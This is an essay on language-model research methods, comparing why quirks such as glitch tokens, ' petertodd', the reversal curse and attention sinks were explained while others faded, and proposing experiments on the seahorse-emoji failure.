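Researchers have largely explained why glitch tokens cause trouble, but not why GPT-3 responded to them in the particular ways it did. Rumbelow and Watkins collected many thousands of replies to their requests to repeat 133 of the tokens. They estimated that about 15 per cent contained the string " newcom", as in "You are a newcommer". GPT models had no difficulty repeating " newcom" itself. Three other fragments, "slaught", "senal" and "volunte", were also common, but much less so than " newcom".

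All four fragments look like unfinished pieces of "newcomer", "slaughter", "arsenal" and "volunteer". They might be leftovers from building the vocabulary, like "practition", which also appeared in some of GPT-3's replies. If so, their output embeddings might happen to score highly when a glitch token disrupts the model's calculations. Rumbelow and Watkins similarly suggested that the tokens might hold privileged positions in GPT-3's embedding space. Neither GPT-2 nor GPT-J showed any sign of the " newcom" effect, so testing either idea would require GPT-3's embeddings, which are unreleased.

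The token " petertodd" led to stranger reports. In *The ‘ petertodd’ phenomenon*, Watkins describes asking several GPT-3 models for poems, stories and word associations. One of them, davinci-instruct-beta, mostly wrote bleak or hostile poems and associated the token with words such as "tyrant" and "antagonist". Another, text-davinci-003, tended to write cheerful poems about someone else. Watkins asked it for a poem about " petertodd" 2,000 times and counted the names it used:

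| Name in the poem | Poems | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Leilan | 1,042 | 52% |
| Pyrrha | 488 | 24% |
| Skydragon | 485 | 24% |
| Tsukuyomi | 168 | 8% |
| petertodd | 12 | 0.6% |

The first four are characters in Puzzle & Dragons, the mobile game behind several glitch tokens. This suggests that the model had confused one poorly trained token with others, but doesn't explain why it produced these in particular. Two GPT-3 models replied in different tones, which suggests that fine-tuning also influenced the replies. Watkins thought that mathematics might explain why the token caused erratic behaviour, but not why it caused this kind.

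When OpenAI changed ChatGPT in February 2023, the model began to write ordinary verse about the Bitcoin developer Peter Todd. Watkins thought ChatGPT was now receiving the name as three tokens, "pet", "erto" and "dd". That would fit the usual explanation of glitch tokens, but it does not explain where the tyrants and goddesses came from.

Watkins warned in April 2023 that access to the unpatched models might not last. LessWrong's index *Glitch Tokens* lists a January 2024 post of his about "the final days of open GPT-3 research", and OpenAI has since withdrawn the models. The saved replies are still available, so anyone can recount the names in the poems. But nobody outside OpenAI can give those models a new prompt or alter an embedding, so outsiders can't run the third test. In December 2024 Watkins published a post on " petertodd" and " Leilan" in GPT-2 and GPT-J, which researchers can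 still study. Those models' behaviour may offer hints about GPT-3's, but not for " newcom", because the effect never appeared in them.

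## What separated the observations that matured from those that faded

Careful first measurements don't fully explain why some observations matured and others faded. The winter-break claim faded even though it came with a control condition and nearly a thousand answers. Glitch tokens, which began with a chatbot insulting people who asked it to repeat a word, became one of the best-explained quirks. The table compares ten cases on seven features that might matter. "Open model" means that a model with public weights shows the effect, and "variable cause" means that people outside the company that made the model can change the proposed cause.

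| Case | Early measurement | Fair baseline | Open model | Variable cause | Several model families | Practical cost | Small model shows it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glitch tokens | 17 of 85 repeated, against 100 of 100 words | yes | yes | yes | yes | low | yes | matured |
| Reversal curse | 0% against 96.7% | yes | yes | yes | yes | moderate | yes | matured |
| Out-of-context reasoning | 17% against 2% | yes | yes | yes | yes | possibly high | yes | matured, mostly in small models |
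| Lost in the middle | over 20 points | yes | yes | partly | yes | high | yes | cause disputed |
| Attention sinks | perplexity 5,158 against 5.40 | yes | yes | yes | yes | high | yes | matured |
| Winter break | 4.9% | yes | no | yes | untested | low | no | stopped at test 1 |
| Tips | unclear | only later | unclear | yes | mixed results | low | no | stopped at test 2 |
| Prime numbers | 97.6% to 2.4% | only later | no | no | no | high for some users | no | stopped at test 2 |
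| Inverse scaling | varied by task | yes | partly | partly | yes | uncertain | no | mostly stopped at test 4 |
| " newcom" and " petertodd" | " newcom" in about 15% of replies | unclear | no | no | no | low | no | stopped at test 3 |

Some of these entries are judgement calls, above all in the cost column.

### Each feature has exceptions

The size of an effect mostly determines how many answers other people need to check it. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between two prompts, an experimenter needs roughly 16/d² answers to each, where d is the difference divided by the standard deviation of the answers. Lynch's gap had a d of about 0.34, which gives the earlier figure of about 140 answers per month. A d of 1 would require only 16 answers, and a d of 0.1 would require 1,600. But people can still misinterpret a large effect. GPT-4's drop in accuracy on prime numbers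 was the most dramatic result among the faded cases, and it mostly reflected a new default answer. Research on out-of-context reasoning matured even though it started from a model that got only 17 per cent of its answers right.

A fair baseline would have exposed the problem with the prime numbers immediately. Lynch and the inverse scaling contest both had baselines, which guard against mistaken observations but don't identify causes.

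Access to a model's weights can help explain an odd observation even if people first saw the effect in a different model. Glitch tokens were most striking in GPT-3, whose weights OpenAI never released, but researchers explained them by studying GPT-2, GPT-J and OLMo, which are open and showed the same effect. For the " newcom" replies, researchers had no open model that did so.

The company that trains a closed model has more ways to investigate it than outsiders do. According to Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026), OpenAI found that ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" had risen by 175 per cent after the release of GPT-5.1. A "nerdy" personality that users could select produced 2.5 per cent of all replies but 66.7 per cent of the uses of the word, a rate per reply about 78 times that in the rest of ChatGPT's output. OpenAI then audited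 the reward it had used to train this personality, which outsiders could not have done, although they could have counted the word. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets, the reward tended to favour answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" over other answers to the same problem. These figures are still correlations, and the third test would require two models that differ only in whether training included that reward.

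An observation can also fade even when its cause is easy to vary. It takes seconds to change "May" to "December" in a prompt, or to change the size of the tip offered to the model. The claims that these changes affect a model's answers faded anyway, because a quick test settles little if the effect depends on the task and the wording in ways nobody has worked out.

An effect that appears in several model families isn't one company's accident, but it may not last. Inverse scaling appeared in models from several companies, then reversed on most tasks as the models grew. An effect's presence in many families also doesn't identify its cause. The position effect is in nearly every family anyone has examined, and researchers still disagree about why. Attention sinks are just as widespread, but different models produce them through different circuits.

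Engineers looked into attention sinks because the sinks got in the way of saving memory. Glitch tokens caused users almost no trouble, but they were explained too. Practical trouble can even make an explanation less likely, because a company with annoyed customers wants the problem gone even if nobody understands it. OpenAI appears to have patched the glitch tokens in ChatGPT long before anyone had tested their cause.

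The small-model column divides the table most neatly, with the first five cases on one side and the last five on the other. This is plausibly because a model with a few layers takes little enough compute to train many times with one thing changed, as the third test requires, and is simple enough to prove theorems about. The position effect is an exception. Small models reproduce it in two ways, through the architecture of an untrained network and through the mixture of tasks in training, so experiments on them provided evidence but also led to a dispute over the cause.

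The cases that matured seem to share two steps. Researchers reproduced the effect in a system they could take apart, and then showed that it was the same effect as in the original system. For the position effect, they have so far completed only the first step.

### Reasons to distrust the comparison

All ten cases became well known, and selecting famous cases can create false patterns. Suppose that half of 100 quirks are striking and half have an explanation, and that striking quirks are no more or less likely than others to have one. Suppose also that people remember a quirk if it is striking or explained.

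| | Explained | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Striking | 25 | 25 |
| Not striking | 25 | 25 (forgotten) |

Among the 75 quirks that people remember, researchers have explained half of the striking ones and all of the others, so striking quirks would look harder to explain. The same kind of selection could be why effect size seems unimportant in the ten real cases, since a weak effect that nobody explained is unlikely to have become famous.

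Open models, causes that can be varied and small models also mostly appear in the same rows, because anyone who has a model's weights can overwrite an embedding, compare the model with other open ones and train a smaller version of the same design. Ten cases are too few to tell which of these features matters. The features were also chosen after the outcomes were known, which adds to the problem.

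Attention from researchers is harder still to separate from success. If every group that studies a quirk has an independent 10 per cent chance of finding its cause, then

chance that someone finds it = 1 − 0.9ᵏ

where k is the number of groups. One group succeeds 10 per cent of the time, ten groups 65 per cent and twenty groups 88 per cent. A quirk that twenty groups study will usually mature and one that a single person studies usually won't, even if the two are equally difficult. The reversal curse attracted at least a dozen papers, while the work on " petertodd" was largely Watkins's. Progress attracts attention in turn, because a new group can start from an existing dataset or theorem. The small models in the table may therefore be a sign that many people were already interested.

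A sounder comparison would start with a long list of quirks, written before anyone knew how they would turn out, and randomly assign research groups to study them. Nobody is likely to assign groups at random, but there is a serious argument for making the list.

### Describing before explaining

*Generative Models as a Complex Systems Science* (Holtzman, West and Zettlemoyer, 2023) argues that researchers should work out what language models do before asking why. It imagines a "Newformer", a model that has no attention but outperforms every transformer. The Newformer costs too much for anyone to retrain, and smaller versions behave differently. Methods that examine attention would be useless on it, much as methods built for the gates of older recurrent networks were on transformers. A good inventory of behaviours would still apply, because anyone could check whether the Newformer copies names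 from its input or falls into repetition.

Copying is the main example from real research of an observation that matured. Researchers noticed that transformers reproduce spans of text from their own context, which led others to find attention heads that do the copying. Studying these heads led to the discovery of induction heads, which continue more abstract patterns and seem to be responsible for much of a model's ability to learn from examples in the prompt. Work that started from models' internals was less successful. Several groups found that the embeddings in language models are anisotropic, meaning that they point in similar directions, and tried to correct this as a defect. Later studies suggested that it may be harmless or even helpful.

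Holtzman and colleagues also propose a measure of how good a description is:

information = uncertainty about the output − uncertainty that remains given the description

Suppose GPT-4 is asked whether numbers are prime, with half the questions going to each version and half the numbers prime. If the answer depends only on the version, as Narayanan and Kapoor's results suggest, each answer carries 1 bit of uncertainty, the same as a coin toss. Knowing the version removes 0.84 bits of that uncertainty, while knowing whether the number is prime removes none. "The default answer changed" is therefore a good description of these answers, and "GPT-4 used to recognise primes" is a worthless one. Holtzman and colleagues add a penalty for length, so if a list of 133 odd tokens and the rule that tokens rare in training fail predicted the failures equally well, the rule would score better.

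They don't expect access to models to replace description of what the models do. If every company released its models tomorrow, they argue, researchers would still struggle to explain how ChatGPT writes a short story, because nobody can say what writing a story consists of. A vague description is also hard to refute. In 2022, two researchers suggested that the image generator DALL·E 2 had a hidden vocabulary of nonsense words with consistent meanings. A critic can show that one word doesn't have the meaning the researchers proposed, but other words still might.

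Karl Popper popularized the opposing view in the philosophy of science, that observers can't record anything useful until they have a theory or a problem to guide what they look for. A model can produce endless text, and most facts about that text are of no interest. But a theory can also lead people to dismiss valid observations. Asterisk's *Are We Smart Enough to Know How Smart AIs Are?* describes how Jane Goodall met with scepticism when she reported chimpanzees using tools. Darwin's contemporaries had accepted that apes used tools, but by Goodall's time the prevailing belief was that only humans did.

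The cases mostly support Holtzman and colleagues' view that an investigation should start by describing the behavior. The claims about prime numbers and tips went wrong because people interpreted what they saw before describing it properly. With glitch tokens, readers found the usernames that led to the tokenizer in long, rather aimless lists of strange strings. Theory also misled people early on. Rumbelow and Watkins followed the centroid hypothesis and tabulated distances that turned out to mean different things in different models. Lynch, following the idea of a winter break, compared two months when he could have compared twelve.

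Later progress came mostly from theory. A mathematical account of what a model stores led researchers to test three position encodings on reversed pairs of letters, and to add "The name of Alice is Alice" to a training set. A catalogue of behaviours is unlikely to have suggested either experiment. A catalogue can also go out of date, as most of the trends from the inverse scaling contest did.

### The seahorse emoji

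Unicode has no seahorse emoji, though many people are certain they remember one. (*Long time no sea*, on bubbles.town, does report a seahorse pictogram in the manual of a Toshiba word processor from 1988.) On 6 September 2025, according to the *Seahorse Benchmark* (2025), an X user posted a screenshot of ChatGPT failing to recognize that the emoji doesn't exist. Theia Vogel, an AI researcher, then asked GPT-5 Instant, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro about the emoji and reported on the blog vgel.me that all three gave odd answers.

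A typical failed reply contains a claim that the seahorse emoji exists, followed by a different emoji, a correction and another attempt. The heise article *ChatGPT turns off when asked for seahorse emoji* describes GPT-5 producing horses, unicorns and sea animals before it reached the right answer.

Vogel's explanation relies on the logit lens, which scores the activations from a middle layer against the output embeddings to show which tokens the model would favour if it stopped there. *The Model Has No Seahorse* (Spicker, 2026) recounts the finding that the late layers contain something that works like "seahorse + emoji". For an emoji that exists, the output step would turn such a combination into the right token. When the emoji doesn't exist, the model outputs the closest available token, such as a fish, according to an explanation by Brian Huang quoted in Science Surf's *Is there a seahorse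 emoji?* (2025).

Suppose, for example, that the model's representation is (1, 0.8, 1.5), where the numbers stand for sea creature, horse and emoji. Each candidate's score is the dot product of its vector with that representation.

| Candidate | Output embedding | Score | Probability without a seahorse emoji | Probability with one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fish emoji | (1, 0, 1) | 2.5 | 43% | 22% |
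| Horse emoji | (0, 1, 1) | 2.3 | 35% | 18% |
| The word "seahorse" | (1, 1, 0) | 1.8 | 21% | 11% |
| Seahorse emoji | (1, 1, 1) | 3.3 | – | 49% |

The probabilities have to add up to one, so the model always outputs some token, however poor the match. Attention heads have a use for a sink because of the same constraint. Once the model has written the fish, the fish is part of its input, and the model tries again because it can now recognise the fish as the wrong animal.

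The account explains less about why the model responded as if the emoji existed. In a passage quoted in duncan.dev's *Why do LLMs freak out over the seahorse emoji?*, Vogel gives two possible reasons. Models may have learned the error from people who believe the emoji exists, or they may have generalised from the other sea animals that have emoji. Unicode rejected a formal proposal for a seahorse emoji in 2018, and text about the proposal may also have contributed.

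Spicker seems wrong to argue that the model's knowledge is correct and only its output fails, so that no amount of factual training data would help. Claiming that a seahorse emoji exists is a factual error, and nothing about the model's vocabulary prevents it from writing "there isn't one". When heise tested Gemini and Meta AI, both had information about Vogel's post and answered correctly. That information was enough to produce the right answer, whether it came from training or from a search.

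The quirk has passed the first of the five tests, since several people got the same behaviour from models of different companies. Its conditions are only partly known. *PhantomBench* (2026), which asks models about terms and entities that don't exist, suggests that wording will matter. Its six main models made things up in 33.4 per cent of cases when asked what such a thing meant, but in 16.2 per cent when asked whether it existed. It also found that models that often declined to answer questions about invented concepts tended to decline relatively often on real ones. A seahorse test therefore needs questions about real emoji as well, because otherwise a model that always denies an emoji exists would get a perfect score.

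Spicker offers something like a new case for the fourth test, the rare word "ununderstandable". Models reportedly deny that the word exists or define it wrongly. But a tokenizer can build it from smaller pieces, so the model has a way to write it. The reports come from a Reddit thread that Spicker couldn't fully verify, and the essay adds no experiment.

### The experiment still missing

The logit lens can only display tokens that exist, so "seahorse + emoji" is an inference from a mixture of related tokens. The lens also reads activations without changing them, so it doesn't show that later layers use what it picks up. The third test needs an intervention, which is difficult to design because the seahorse case combines a false belief that the emoji exists with the lack of an emoji to output.

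Blocking a real emoji would separate them. An experimenter could take an open model, set the probability of the octopus emoji to zero and ask for an octopus. The model's belief that the emoji exists is then true, and only the output is missing. Telling the model in the prompt that Unicode has no seahorse emoji does the reverse, correcting the belief and leaving the output as it was. If Vogel's explanation is right, the results should look like this:

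| | Output available | Output missing |
|---|---|---|
| Model believes the emoji exists | writes it | writes a similar one, then corrects itself |
| Model believes it doesn't exist | says so | says so |

If the model blocked from writing the octopus emoji wrote one wrong animal and then continued without looping, a missing output would not be enough to cause the loop. Many emoji take several tokens, so the experimenter would have to choose a model that writes the octopus as one token, or block the token that distinguishes it from other animals.

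Adding a seahorse token is more tempting but harder to interpret. The experimenter could estimate its output embedding from other animals, by averaging the difference between each animal's emoji and its name, then test whether the model outputs it. The token would also need a sensible input embedding. Without one, it would be an untrained vocabulary entry, and the experiment might replace the seahorse problem with a glitch-token problem.

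Researchers could also subtract the "seahorse + emoji" direction from the activations, but *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) gives a reason for caution. In its two settings, the steering vectors that reliably changed a model's answers were 77 and 26 times as long as the typical change in activations when the model does the task unaided. Steering at the natural size had very little effect, as did transplanting the natural activation at a single layer. An edit many times the natural size may push the model towards an answer without using its normal route, so stopping the seahorse loop with such a vector would be weak evidence of what causes the loop. Blocking a token avoids this problem because it leaves the activations before the choice unchanged.

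The choice of model matters too, because publicity has probably changed how models respond. Training data from after September 2025 may include many discussions of the seahorse emoji, and a model trained on it could answer correctly for that reason alone. Researchers could avoid this by testing models with older training data, or by asking about other plausible emoji that Unicode lacks and that haven't had the same publicity.
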